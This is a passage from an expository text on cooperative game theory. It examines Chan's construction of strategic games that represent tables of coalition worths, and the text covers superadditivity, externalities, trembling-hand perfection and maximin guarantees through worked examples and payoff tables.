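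Chan defines *f* and *g* in terms of "potentially strictly dominant" strategies. He conjectures that each coalition's own plan is dominant, writes the payoffs on that assumption, and then verifies it. Defining *f* and *g* by whether the names match gives the same payoffs without the apparent circularity.

### Two players

Take the same two players, who are worth nothing apart and 4 together, with θ = 2. Suppose player 1 names herself and player 2 names the pair. Only player 1 matches, so her *f* is 2 − 1 = 1 and her *g* is 1, and she gets 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Player 2's *f* is −2 and *g* is 0, so player 2 gets 2 × (−2) + 0 = −4.

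| | Player 2 names herself | Player 2 names the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 names herself | 0, 0 | 3, −4 |
| Player 1 names the pair | −4, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Defecting here means naming oneself, which gives a separate player 0 instead of −4 if the other names herself, and 3 instead of 2 if the other names the pair. Two separate players therefore both defect and get 0 each.

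If the two players form a coalition, they compare total payoffs. The total is 0 if both name themselves, −1 if their choices differ, and 4 if both name the pair. Both therefore name the pair, and the game gives the required worths of 0 for each player alone and 4 for the pair.

For these worths θ must be greater than 1, because a player whose partner names the pair gets θ + 1 by naming herself and 2 by also naming the pair. If θ were 0.5, she would get only 1.5 by naming herself, so both naming the pair would again be an equilibrium between separate players, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's game. For a general joint worth *a*, θ must exceed both *a*/2 − 1 and 1 − *a*. The second bound ensures that the pair prefers *a* to the total of 1 − θ from a mismatch, and it matters only when *a* is less than 1.

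### Three players

Now suppose there are three players, each worth 0 when all three are separate. Any pair is worth 2 and leaves the outsider worth 1, and all three together are worth 6. The outsider gains when the other two merge, so the externality is positive. The table is strictly superadditive, since two separate players raise their joint worth from 0 to 2 by merging, and a pair and the outsider raise theirs from 3 to 6.

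Each player has four strategies, which gives 64 profiles. Everyone matches in only five of them, one for each way of grouping the players. When θ = 2, a player who fails to match gets −6. A player who names herself gets 5 if nobody else matches and 3 if one other player does. Two players who match as a pair get 4 each if the third player does not match.

The table below shows player 1's payoffs when she acts alone, for five of the sixteen combinations of choices by the others.

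| Players 2 and 3 | Player 1 names herself | Player 1's best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Each names herself | 0 | −6 |
| Both name {2, 3} | 1 | −6 |
| 2 names {1, 2}, 3 names herself | 3 | 1 |
| 2 names {1, 2}, 3 names {1, 3} | 5 | 4 |
| Both name {1, 2, 3} | 5 | 2 |

She also does better by naming herself in the other eleven combinations. For instance, suppose player 2 has named the pair {1, 2} and player 3 has named herself. If player 1 joins the pair, she gets 1, half the pair's worth. If she names herself, she leaves player 2 without a match and gets 3.

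If players 1 and 2 form a coalition, their total depends on what player 3 names.

| Player 3 names | Players 1 and 2 both name {1, 2} | Their best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | 2 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 8 | 6 |
| {2, 3} | 8 | 6 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 8 | 6 |

In the last three rows, the best alternative to both players naming the pair is for each to name herself. Naming the pair is better whatever player 3 chooses. Player 3 does best by naming herself, so the pair gets 2 and player 3 gets 1. The coalition of all three gets 6 if everyone names it, and every other profile gives the three players a total of at most 3.

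For these worths, Chan's conditions require θ to be greater than 1. His general three-player example contains two slips. He writes *a*, *c* and *e* for the worths of the three pairs and *b*, *d* and *f* for the worths of the corresponding outsiders, and then requires *a*, *c* and *f* to be positive. The last of these should be *e*. Strict superadditivity requires each pair to obtain more than its members' separate total of 0, but an outsider's worth can be negative because a merger may harm her.

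His list of lower bounds for θ also omits the worth of all three players minus 6, divided by 3. The omission matters only if that worth exceeds 9. If it were 12 and the other worths stayed the same, the printed list would allow θ to be 1.8. But if player 3 named {1, 2, 3}, players 1 and 2 would get 7.6 by naming their pair and 8 by naming all three, so naming their pair would not be dominant. Chan's general proof uses a complete threshold that includes this bound.

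### Why each coalition's own plan dominates

The proof starts with any coalition of *s* of the *n* players and holds the outsiders' choices fixed. Let *k* be the total number of players who match when the coalition follows its own plan. Under some alternative, let *m* be the number of coalition members who match and *l* the total number of players who match.

When the coalition follows its plan, an outsider can match only by naming a coalition made up entirely of outsiders. The *k* − *s* outsiders who do so match regardless of what the members choose, so *l* is at least *k* − *s* + *m*.

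Under its plan, the coalition's total for *f* is *s*(*n* − *k*). Under the alternative, *m* members get *n* − *l* each and the others get −*n* each, for a total of *m*(*n* − *l*) − (*s* − *m*)*n*. This total is largest when *l* is as small as possible. Chan substitutes the smallest value and finds that the plan's total is higher by at least (*s* − *m*)(2*n* − *k* − *m*). If the alternative leaves any member without a match, *m* is less than *s*, and this bound is positive because *k* is at most *n* and *m* is less than *n*.

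If every member matches under the alternative, the plan's lead in *f* is *s*(*l* − *k*). The lead is positive whenever a member matches in a coalition that includes an outsider, because that outsider would have no match if the members followed their plan. It is zero only if the members split into smaller coalitions among themselves.

In that case the comparison depends on *g*. If some outsider fails to match, each member's *g* is the size of her coalition, so the plan gives a coalition of *s* members a total of *s*², and a split gives the sum of the squares of the parts' sizes. For three members, the plan gives 9 and a split gives at most 5. If everyone matches, the plan gives the coalition its worth, and a split gives the sum of the parts' worths. Chan uses strict superadditivity here to conclude that the plan gives more.

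Even when *f* is higher under the plan, *g* may be higher under the alternative, as in the two-player game, where naming the pair would have given a player a *g* of 2 instead of 1. For each such case, Chan divides the difference in *g* by the difference in *f*. If θ exceeds the largest of these ratios, every coalition's own plan strictly dominates.

A referee for the journal *Games* asked for a rigorous argument that this threshold exists for any number of players. Chan answered that a finite game has only finitely many ratios to compare. Computing them all soon becomes impractical, since ten players with 512 strategies each have more than 10²⁷ profiles, but the analyst does not need the exact threshold. The plan's lead in *f* is always a whole number, so any θ above the largest possible advantage in *g* is large enough, and the analyst can bound that advantage using only the table of worths.

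Once θ is large enough, every coalition in every grouping follows its own plan, so everyone matches and *f* is zero. Each coalition then gets exactly the worth listed for it in the table.

### Mergers of three or more coalitions

The definition of superadditivity compares two coalitions with the single coalition they form by merging, but the proof has to rule out splits into any number of parts. The condition for two coalitions implies the condition for any number when there are no externalities, but it may not when there are.

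*Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero 2022) gives a three-player example. Each player is worth 3 when all are separate, any pair is worth 7 and leaves the outsider with 0, and all three together are worth 8. Every merger of two coalitions is profitable, since a pair gets 7 instead of 6 and the coalition of all three gets 8 instead of 7. Yet the three players end up with less than the total of 9 they had when separate. The first merger raises the pair's total payoff by 1 but lowers the outsider's payoff by 3.

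This table is strictly superadditive by Chan's definition, but no finite game can represent it. If a game did, the three separate players would have an equilibrium with an expected total of 9, so at least one strategy profile would give them a total of 9 or more. Acting together, they could choose that profile, so their joint worth would be at least 9. The same argument applies to a rationalizable profile. In Chan's construction, the coalition of all three would have each member name herself.

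Hafalir (2007), in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities*, had already pointed out that this kind of superadditivity does not ensure that the coalition of all players achieves the largest total. Montero calls a table *fully cohesive* if merging any number of coalitions never lowers their combined total while the other players stay grouped as they were. Chan's proof is valid if every such merger raises that total.

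Strict superadditivity is enough when there are no negative externalities. Suppose three coalitions merge in two steps. When the first two merge, they gain and the third does not lose. When the third joins them, there is a further gain. The same reasoning covers any number of coalitions. The theorem therefore holds as Chan states it for all characteristic functions and for tables in which outsiders benefit from a merger, such as the one for the contribution problem. For tables with negative externalities, the analyst has to check the larger mergers separately.

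Even if the coalition of everyone achieves the largest total, the construction may fail for a smaller coalition. In one of Montero's four-player tables, all four together are worth 15 and four separate players are worth 3 each, but if three of them merge without the fourth, their total falls from 9 to 8. In Chan's game, when the fourth player names only themselves, each of the other three would rather name only themselves too. Some other game might still represent the table.

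A game can also represent a table that is not superadditive. When three identical firms compete by choosing quantities, two firms that merge earn less together than they did separately. The market is itself a strategic game, and it represents the resulting table under Nash equilibrium.

### From dominance to rationalizability

The theorem for rationalizability follows directly. A strictly dominant plan is the only best response to every belief, so the first round of deletion removes every other plan. The one profile left in each composite game is both the only rationalizable profile and the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives every coalition its worth.

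This requires much less than common knowledge of rationality. Each coalition only has to be rational and know its own payoffs. It does not need to know whether the others are rational, and its beliefs about them can be correlated or independent. The theorem would hold for any solution concept that makes a prediction and never predicts a strictly dominated strategy, so it gives no evidence about the harder games, in which players have to reason through several rounds.

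In any finite game, with or without dominant plans, representation under rationalizability implies representation under Nash equilibrium. This relies on John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium, but an infinite game may have none. In the earlier example, where two firms could charge any price above 0, there is no Nash equilibrium because either firm would always want to undercut the other. Pearce's version of rationalizability still leaves each firm one price, 50. If the firms share the customers equally at that price, each has a definite payoff of 1,250 under his version and none under Nash equilibrium.

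### The referees' objections

*Games* published the referees' reports on *Non-Cooperative Representations of Cooperative Games* together with Chan's replies. One referee called it "extremely restrictive" to require that every coalition have a strictly dominant joint strategy, except in degenerate or constant-sum games. Chan accepted in the revised article that this condition is rare in many economic situations. He replied that he uses such games only to prove that a representation exists, and does not claim that every representation has this form.

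The requirement is demanding. Suppose every payoff in a three-player game with four strategies each is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. For a given player to have a dominant strategy, one of her four strategies must be best against all sixteen combinations of the others' choices. The probability of this is 4 × (1/4)¹⁶, which is less than one in a billion. Dominance solvability is a weaker requirement, but *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) shows that in two-player games with random payoffs it also becomes vanishingly rare as the number of strategies grows.

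However, economic situations do not have random payoffs, and the referee's exception is too narrow. In the contribution problem, every coalition has a strictly dominant plan, although the game is neither degenerate nor constant-sum. Whether a coalition benefits from contributing depends only on its size. In the variant that requires at least two contributions, a single player has no dominant plan, because that player's best choice depends on what the others do.

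The same referee objected that Chan assumes free and externally enforced agreements, which removes the commitment problems that many researchers want to study. Chan replied that the analyst can subtract the cost of making an agreement from the coalition's worth, so the assumption does not affect whether a representation exists. That is true only if the cost is smaller than the gain from merging. If the two players who are worth 4 together had to spend 5 on a contract, their joint worth would be −1, less than the total of 0 they get apart. No game could represent that table, because in a composite game the pair can always play as its members would have played separately.

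Chan distinguished between what a coalition could obtain with a binding agreement and whether its members would want to keep to one. The table of worths covers only the first, and he argued that defining it commonly assumes external enforcement. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but his construction relies on enforcement more than many games do, because every player's strictly dominant strategy is to name herself. Whenever two or more players form a coalition, each member would do better by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. In the two-player example, a player who breaks it gets 3 instead of 2 and leaves her partner with −4.

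Another referee wanted the article to connect solutions of strategic games with solutions of cooperative games, such as the core, the set of divisions of the total that no coalition can improve on by leaving. Chan answered that this was a separate project and that he took no position on how players should divide what they obtain. His theorem therefore does not predict which coalitions will form or what each member will receive.

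### Different games with the same worths

Bernheim's game shows how much a table of worths leaves out. Its worths under Nash equilibrium are 3, 3 and 9, which are strictly superadditive, so Chan's construction gives another game with the same table. The threshold for θ is 3.5, and the payoffs below use θ = 4.

| | Column player names himself | Column player names the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Row player names herself | 3, 3 | 5, −8 |
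| Row player names the pair | −8, 5 | 4.5, 4.5 |

In this game, rationality alone leads separate players to 3 each, whereas in Bernheim's game they are certain to reach 3 each only if their expectations about each other are correct. Someone who knew only that the players were worth 3 each apart and 9 together could not tell which game they were playing. Chan's game therefore gives no reason to think that the players in Bernheim's game will reach their equilibrium.

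The two games also differ in which breaches a contract would have to deter. In Chan's version, either player can break the agreement to raise her own payoff from 4.5 to 5, which cuts the other's to −8. In Bernheim's game, the pair's best profile gives the row player 10 and the column player −1 before any transfer of money. The column player can raise his payoff to 0 by switching to b1 or b3, which cuts hers to 0.

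Even within Chan's family of games, the table of worths does not determine how much a player gains by breaking the agreement. When two players are worth nothing apart and 4 together, any θ above 1 gives the same worths. But a player who breaks the agreement gets 3 if θ is 2. If θ is 100, she gets 101 and her partner gets −200. Working out how strong enforcement must be therefore requires the strategies and payoffs.

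The theorem establishes that a large class of tables is consistent with rational play by coalitions that cannot make agreements with one another. This result has some content, because Montero's three-player table fails the test. Chan makes no claim about whether a constructed game suits a particular economic problem. He suggests looking for representations with less restrictive payoffs and leaves open whether similar results hold when players have incomplete information about the game.

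## Coalitions that gain nothing by merging

Chan's construction gives every coalition a strictly dominant plan only if every merger raises the total of those who merge, and many mergers don't. For example, a second buyer who values the object at 80 euros could join the seller who values it at 40 and the buyer who values it at 100. The seller and the first buyer are together worth 60, the seller and the second buyer 40, and the two buyers nothing, since neither owns the object. All three are worth 60, the same as the seller and the first buyer alone, so these worths are weakly but not strictly superadditive.

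In Chan's game, two buyers acting as a coalition have two equally good plans when the seller names himself. They can follow the coalition's own plan, in which both name their pair, or each can name only himself. The composite game therefore has more than one solution, which is a problem if the solutions give some coalition different payoffs.

### Ties that affect nobody else

Chan proves that every weakly superadditive characteristic function has a game that represents it under Nash equilibrium. Such a function has no externalities, so if the two buyers split, they still get 0 and so does the seller.

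The proof takes an equilibrium in which every coalition follows its own plan and lets one coalition switch to a plan that gives it the same payoff. The switch leaves everyone's payoff unchanged. This comparison covers one coalition at a time, but in larger games several coalitions may have ties and may all switch at once or choose at random. Chan also states the result only for Nash equilibrium. An argument by deletion covers simultaneous switches and random choices, and extends the result to rationalizability.

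As in the strict case, a large enough θ ensures that a coalition's own plan beats every alternative except possibly a *split*, in which the members divide into smaller groups and each group names itself. A split can tie only if all the outsiders match, in which case the coalition gets the sum of the smaller groups' worths instead of its own worth. A split is therefore strictly dominated if that sum is less than the coalition's worth, and only weakly dominated if the two are equal.

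The first round of deletion leaves each coalition with only its own plan and the splits that preserve its worth. In all of these plans, members match among themselves, so everyone matches in every combination of the remaining plans. Each coalition then gets its worth, either whole or as a sum of smaller worths. No coalition can do better by changing plans, so the deletion stops. Every rationalizable profile and every Nash equilibrium, including those in mixed strategies, therefore gives every coalition its worth.

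This result requires no more knowledge than the result for strict superadditivity. If every coalition is rational, one round is enough to determine the payoffs, even though the analyst cannot tell which of the tied plans each coalition will choose.

### Ties that affect an outsider

With externalities, a coalition that is indifferent about merging may determine what another player gets. Suppose three players are each worth 0 when all are separate. Players 1 and 2 are also worth 0 as a pair, but their merger raises player 3's worth from 0 to 1. Each of the other two pairs is worth 2 and leaves its outsider worth 1. All three together are worth 6, and θ is 2.

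When players 1 and 2 merge, the pair has sixteen joint plans. Its own plan strictly dominates fourteen of them, and the table shows the payoffs from the remaining two.

| Player 3 names | Both name {1, 2} | Each names only herself |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | pair 0, player 3 gets 1 | pair 0, player 3 gets 0 |
| Any other coalition | pair 8, player 3 gets −6 | pair 6, player 3 gets −6 |

Player 3's strictly dominant strategy is to name herself, and the pair then gets 0 whether it names itself or splits. Both plans are therefore rationalizable, and each is played in some Nash equilibrium. If the pair names itself with probability *p*, player 3's expected payoff is *p*, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. Player 3 therefore has no definite worth under either concept, and the game does not represent the table.

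Player 3 would be willing to pay the pair a little to name itself, but the composite game does not allow agreements between coalitions.

Player 3's worth is undetermined even when she and the pair predict each other perfectly, so the problem does not come from dropping the equilibrium assumption. In three-player games, Chan's construction fails in this way whenever a pair gains nothing by merging but changes the outsider's worth by doing so.

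### Small mistakes as a tie-breaker

Chan's remedy is to replace Nash equilibrium with trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. As van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, Selten treated complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality. Players make mistakes with small probabilities, and the analyst examines what happens as these probabilities shrink to zero.

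A Nash equilibrium of a strategic game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of profiles that give every strategy positive probability, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to every profile in the sequence. The equilibrium strategies must therefore remain best responses under some pattern of mistakes, but not necessarily under all of them. Van Damme notes that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium and that none of them uses a weakly dominated strategy.

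Suppose player 3 names the wrong coalition with a total probability of 1 in 1,000. The pair then expects 0.008 from naming itself and 0.006 from splitting, so it names itself. The difference shrinks as mistakes become rarer but never reaches zero. The pair therefore names itself in every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and player 3 gets 1, as the table of worths requires.

Chan's general argument works the same way. A coalition's own plan is never worse than splitting and is strictly better if some outsider fails to match. Once mistakes make every combination of choices possible, the coalition's own plan is its only best response. Chan concludes that every weakly superadditive partition function has a game that represents it under trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

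He adds that each composite game has only one such equilibrium, which isn't quite right for the coalition of all players, because it has no outsiders to make mistakes. The seller and the two buyers can all name the coalition of three, or the second buyer can name only himself while the seller and the first buyer name their pair. Both plans are perfect, but they give the same total of 60, so the coalition's worth is unaffected.

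The theorem needs the correction that applies to strictly superadditive tables, because no finite game can represent Montero's three-player table under trembling-hand perfect equilibrium either. The theorem holds if merging any number of coalitions never lowers their combined total.

### Rationality and caution

Trembling-hand perfection assumes both equilibrium and mistakes, so it seems a poor fit for an analyst who wanted to assume only rationality, but Chan's game does not need the equilibrium assumption. If each coalition deletes its weakly dominated plans once, only its own plan remains, apart from harmless ties in the coalition of all players.

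Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) show in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty* that if players have some doubt about one another's payoffs, rationality justifies only one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. *The equivalence of the Dekel-Fudenberg iterative procedure and weakly perfect rationalizability* (2000) shows that rationalizability leads to the same set of strategies when players may make small mistakes.

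Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, regard this as the one well-motivated way to strengthen rationalizability slightly. Their cautious kind of rationality requires a choice to be optimal against each of a sequence of beliefs that rule nothing out and converge to the player's actual belief. Common knowledge of this kind of rationality leads to the same procedure. They also point out that small probabilities can express slight doubt about what the others will do instead of real mistakes, so the pair in the example only has to be slightly unsure of player 3.

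But common knowledge of rationality rules out that slight doubt. Naming any coalition but herself is strictly dominated for player 3, so a pair that is certain of her rationality gives those choices probability zero and remains indifferent. The pair has a reason to name itself only if it thinks player 3 might be irrational or have different payoffs.

The order of deletion therefore matters. Pearce proposed another cautious procedure that deletes strictly dominated strategies until none are left, then deletes weakly dominated strategies once, and repeats the cycle. In the example, the strict deletions leave player 3 with one strategy and the pair with two that give it the same payoff. Neither of the two now weakly dominates the other, so both survive and player 3's worth remains undetermined. Hillas and Kohlberg trace such conflicts to two attitudes towards strategies that nobody expects to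 be played. Avoiding weakly dominated strategies means treating these unexpected strategies as relevant for breaking ties, whereas repeated deletion means treating them as irrelevant.

Player 3's worth in a perfect equilibrium can also depend on which mistakes the game includes. Van Damme reports Roger Myerson's objection that adding a strictly dominated strategy can create new perfect equilibria. Suppose player 3 had a fifth strategy that always gave her 1 less than naming herself, and against which the pair got 1 instead of 0 by splitting. If this mistake were more than twice as likely as all her others combined, the pair would split. Both plans would then be perfect, and player 3 would again have no definite worth.

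Myerson's own remedy, proper equilibrium, assumes that players are much less likely to make mistakes that lose them more. The fifth strategy lowers player 3's payoff by only 1, while her other mistakes lower it by at least 6, so the pair would split. Her worth would then fall from 1 to 0 because of a strategy that no rational player uses.

There is also some disagreement about how far the case for one round extends. Frick and Romm's *Rational behavior under correlated uncertainty* finds that in games with incomplete information, the case is very sensitive to how the analyst models the uncertainty.

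Real coalitions are seldom certain of anything about their rivals, so it is reasonable to assume they are cautious. But assuming caution goes beyond assuming rationality, and in Chan's construction caution alone determines what player 3 gets.

### A different game for the same worths

The table itself is not to blame. A small change to the game removes the tie without any assumption about mistakes.

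Suppose player 3 can name herself in two ways, which we can think of as a firm holding its output steady or expanding. Her choice matters only in the two cases below. The first number is the total for players 1 and 2, which they share equally, and the second is player 3's payoff. All other payoffs stay as they were.

| | Player 3 holds | Player 3 expands |
|---|---|---|
| Both name {1, 2} | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
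| Each names only herself | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

If players 1 and 2 have merged, naming the pair is now strictly better for them than splitting, whether player 3 holds or expands. It also remains better than every other plan. Player 3 knows that the pair is rational and expects it to name itself, so player 3 expands. The pair gets 0 and player 3 gets 1.

If all three players are separate, players 1 and 2 each still have a strictly dominant strategy of naming only themselves. Player 3 knows this and holds, so everyone gets 0. The other two pairs still have strictly dominant plans worth 2, and their outsiders get 1. The coalition of all three still gets 6, since no other profile gives it more than 3. The game therefore represents the whole table under rationalizability, and so under Nash equilibrium.

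In this version, the pair would gain 1 by merging if player 3 did not react, but her expansion removes the gain. In Chan's game, player 3 does the same thing whether or not the others have merged. This version requires one more step of reasoning than Chan's game does, since player 3 has to know that the others are rational.

One example does not show that every weakly superadditive table with externalities has a game like this, even if larger mergers never lose money. With more players, several coalitions may be indifferent at once, and each outsider's reaction would have to break one tie without creating another.

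## A coalition against all the others in a zero-sum game

Chan could choose payoffs that left his coalitions with little to predict, but an analyst who starts from a given game cannot choose the payoffs. The oldest method of finding a coalition's worth, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), avoids prediction by defining the worth as what the coalition can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

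Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with zero-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero. They assumed that when a coalition forms, everyone else joins together against it, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The coalition's worth is its maximin payoff, the highest average payoff it can guarantee, possibly by randomizing, no matter what the other side does.

Carpente, Garcia-Jurado and colleagues (2003), in *Values for Strategic Games in Which Players Cooperate*, note that this method relies on von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which Osborne and Rubinstein also used in their proof about dominated strategies. By this theorem, in a finite zero-sum game where both sides may randomize, a side can guarantee as much by moving first as by moving second. Each side can therefore secure a certain average payoff, and the two payoffs add up to zero.

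The maximin payoff is therefore also the Nash equilibrium payoff. In equilibrium neither side gets less than it can secure, because it would switch to the plan that secures that payoff. Since the two sides' payoffs sum to zero, neither gets more. So all equilibria give a coalition the same payoff, and its worth under Nash equilibrium always exists.

### The odd player out

Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, the odd player pays 1 to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. The table shows the combined payoff of players 1 and 2 when they form a coalition. Player 3 gets the same amount with the opposite sign.

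| Players 1 and 2 show | Player 3 shows heads | Player 3 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0 | 2 |
| Two tails | 2 | 0 |
| One of each | −1 | −1 |

If players 1 and 2 show different faces, one of them is the odd player and pays 1 to the other and 1 to player 3, so the coalition loses 1. If they show the same face, the coalition gets at least 0, so they never show different faces.

The remaining game is matching pennies, in which one side wants the faces to match and the other wants them to differ. In its only Nash equilibrium, each side chooses heads or tails with equal probability. If player 3 showed heads more often than tails, the pair would always show two tails, and player 3 would then do better with tails. The pair gets 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its worth is 1.

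Under rationalizability, deletion stops after removing the pair's option of showing one head and one tail, because each remaining choice is a best response to some choice by the other side. The pair shows two heads if it expects tails and two tails if it expects heads. Player 3 shows heads if she expects two heads and tails if she expects two tails. All four combinations of these choices are possible, so the pair may receive 0 or 2 and has no definite worth.

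Bernheim's game already showed that a game can represent a table under Nash equilibrium but not under rationalizability. The odd-player game shows that this can happen even when each side can secure its equilibrium payoff without knowing anything about the other, which is when that payoff is easiest to defend.

### What a coalition expects and what it gets

Common knowledge of rationality does imply that the pair expects at least 1. If the pair thinks player 3 will show heads with probability *q*, it expects 2*q* from two tails and 2(1 − *q*) from two heads, and the larger of these is never below 1. By the same reasoning, player 3 expects at least −1.

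In any game, a rational player expects at least the maximin payoff. The maximin plan yields at least that much against any belief, and a best response to that belief must do at least as well.

The pair may still receive less. Suppose it is 80% sure that player 3 will show heads, so it shows two tails and expects 1.6. Player 3 is 90% sure that the pair will show two tails, so she shows tails and expects −0.2. The pair gets 0. Together the two sides expected 1.4, but their payoffs always add up to zero, so at least one side was too optimistic. In any finite two-sided zero-sum game, the expected payoffs of two rational sides add up to at least zero, and to exactly zero only if the sides' beliefs about each other form a Nash equilibrium.

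The pair could guarantee itself 1 on average, whatever player 3 does, by tossing a coin to decide between two heads and two tails. But a pair that is 80% sure player 3 will play heads expects more from two tails. Tossing the coin is a best response only if the pair believes player 3 is equally likely to play heads or tails.

The shortfall can also occur when the guarantee is a certain payoff rather than an average. Suppose the pair may also call off the round and collect 1 from player 3. A pair that is 80% sure of heads will still show two tails, and if it is wrong, it gets 0 instead of the certain 1.

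### Valuing the game without assuming equilibrium

Some authors justify the maximin payoff by asking how a player should value a zero-sum game before playing it. Carpente and colleagues prove that only one rule for assigning a number to every such game satisfies four conditions:

- A game with a single possible outcome is worth that outcome.
- Raising the player's payoffs never lowers the game's worth.
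- Removing one of the player's dominated strategies changes nothing.
- Removing one of the opponent's dominated strategies changes nothing.

Here a strategy counts as dominated even if the alternative is only equally good. The maximin payoff with randomization is the only rule that satisfies these conditions.

The pair's game, with the mixed pairs deleted, illustrates their proof. Adding a strategy that always gives the pair 1 does not change the game's worth, because an even mixture of two heads and two tails does equally well and the new strategy therefore counts as dominated. For the same reason, we can give player 3 a strategy with which she always loses 1. Lowering every payoff of 2 to 1 cannot raise the game's worth, and it makes the pair's new strategy at least as good as its others. Deleting those others leaves the pair with 1 whatever player 3 does, so the original game is worth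 at least 1. Raising every payoff of 0 to 1 instead, and deleting player 3's other strategies, shows that it is worth at most 1.

The conditions do not mention equilibrium, and two of them resemble steps in the deletion procedure. But the theorem assumes that the payoffs alone determine what a game is worth to a player. A pair that is 80% sure of heads values this game at 1.6, which is consistent with common knowledge of rationality. In *A Neo2 Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, Hart, Modica and Schmeidler instead start from a person's preferences among bets and find conditions under which she ranks every bet by the maximin payoff of the corresponding zero-sum game. A person with such preferences has a reason to use the guarantee, but rationality in Bernheim's sense does not require her to have them.

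Carpente and colleagues also consider players who cannot plausibly randomize or who have no clear preferences among lotteries. For these players, they measure a coalition's worth by what it can guarantee with a single fixed plan. In the odd-player game, this is 0 for the pair and −2 for player 3. These values no longer add up to zero because each side has to assume that the other will guess its plan.

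### When the others do not join forces

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives a single player in this game a worth of −1, because she faces the other two as a pair. In the composite game where all three are separate, each player prefers the face that the other two are more likely to show together. In equilibrium, all three choose heads, all three choose tails, or each chooses between them with even odds. Each equilibrium gives every player 0 on average.

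| Coalition | Guarantee | Nash equilibrium | Rationalizable payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player, others separate | −1 | 0 | −2, 0 or 1 |
| One player, others paired | −1 | −1 | −2 or 0 |
| A pair | 1 | 1 | 0 or 2 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Nash equilibrium, the merger of two players lowers the third player's payoff by 1, a negative externality. The payoff the third player can guarantee itself does not change, because it must hold whatever the others do, and two separate players could happen to show the same face as a pair would. *Non-Cooperative Representations of Cooperative Games* concludes more generally that no game can represent a table with externalities if worths are maximin payoffs, because a coalition can guarantee itself the same amount however the outsiders are grouped.

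The pair gains by matching each other while remaining unpredictable to player 3, which two players who randomize independently cannot do. Whatever odds they use, a third player who knows those odds can choose a face that gives her at least 0 on average. So the lack of externalities depends on measuring worth by what a player can secure before she knows anything about the others' plans. If the outsiders had to commit to their odds first, it would matter whether they could coordinate.

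Von Neumann and Morgenstern's three-player example, the simple majority game, has the same guarantees. Each player names one of the others. If two players name each other, they receive 1/2 each and the third pays 1. Otherwise nobody pays. A pair that acts jointly gets 1 by naming each other, whatever the third player does, and less from any other plan, so here the pair's worth follows from its rationality alone. But when all three are separate, any two of them may name each other in equilibrium, so a player's payoff may be 1/2 or −1. The guarantees give a complete table for both games, while Nash equilibrium gives one only for the odd-player game and rationalizability gives one for neither.

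### Games that are not zero-sum

Most economic situations are not zero-sum. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with this by adding a fictitious player whose payoff is minus the total of everyone else's, which makes any game zero-sum. The fictitious player makes no choices that affect the result, so a real coalition's worth is still the most it can guarantee itself against the other real players. Chan remarks that the resulting tables were never used much.

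Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, applied the idea of a guarantee directly to games with any payoffs. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, gives the definitions in full. Players in these games cannot transfer money, so a coalition's worth is a set of payoff lists, each with one payoff per member. A coalition is *α-effective* for a list if it has a joint plan that gives every member at least the listed payoff whatever the outsiders do. It is *β-effective* if, for every plan of the outsiders, it has a reply that gives every member at least the listed payoff.

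In Aumann's example, players 1 and 2 form a coalition with two joint plans, and player 3 also has two plans. If both sides choose their first plan, player 2 loses 1 to player 1. If both choose their second, player 1 loses 1 to player 2. Otherwise neither gains nor loses. If the coalition knows the probabilities with which player 3 chooses each plan, it can set its own so that both members get 0 on average. No single choice of probabilities achieves this against everything player 3 might do, so the coalition is β-effective but not α-effective for a payoff of 0 each.

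Chan (2025) warns that the two definitions may give different worths in games that are not zero-sum. They give the same worth if members can share money and both sides can randomize jointly, because only the coalition's total matters and the minimax theorem applies to that total whatever the outsiders' own payoffs are. In Aumann's example, the total is always 0.

These worths have two advantages over those based on Nash equilibrium. They exist in every finite game, and they are always at least weakly superadditive. If two coalitions merge, each original coalition can keep using the plan that secured its old worth, since that plan works whatever anyone else does.

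The drawback is that in a game that is not zero-sum, outsiders may hurt themselves by doing the most damage to the coalition. In the contribution problem, players 1 and 2 as a pair will contribute everything, which leaves player 3 with 22 euros. Her guarantee is only 10, because the pair could keep its money, although that would cut the pair's total from 24 to 20. The guarantee is based on a choice that a rational pair would never make, and it leaves out the 12 euros she gains when the other two join. For the same reason, the guarantee for most cartels is zero.

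Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, account for what such threats cost the side making them by having each side maximize the difference between its own total and the other side's. In the contribution problem, the pair would still keep its money, because each contribution raises its own total by 2 euros and player 3's payoff by 6. Kohlberg and Neyman aim to assess the strength of a player's position, including her power to harm others, not to predict how the pair will act if no bargain is possible.

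Repetition better justifies using the guarantee as a coalition's worth. Aumann considers a game that the same players repeat forever, so a group that breaks an arrangement for a quick gain may face retaliation from then on. He finds that the payoffs from which no group can profitably deviate are exactly those that no coalition can improve on when its worth is what the others cannot prevent it from getting. However, this result does not require the retaliation to be in the outsiders' own interest.

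### Guarantee, rationality and equilibrium in Bernheim's game

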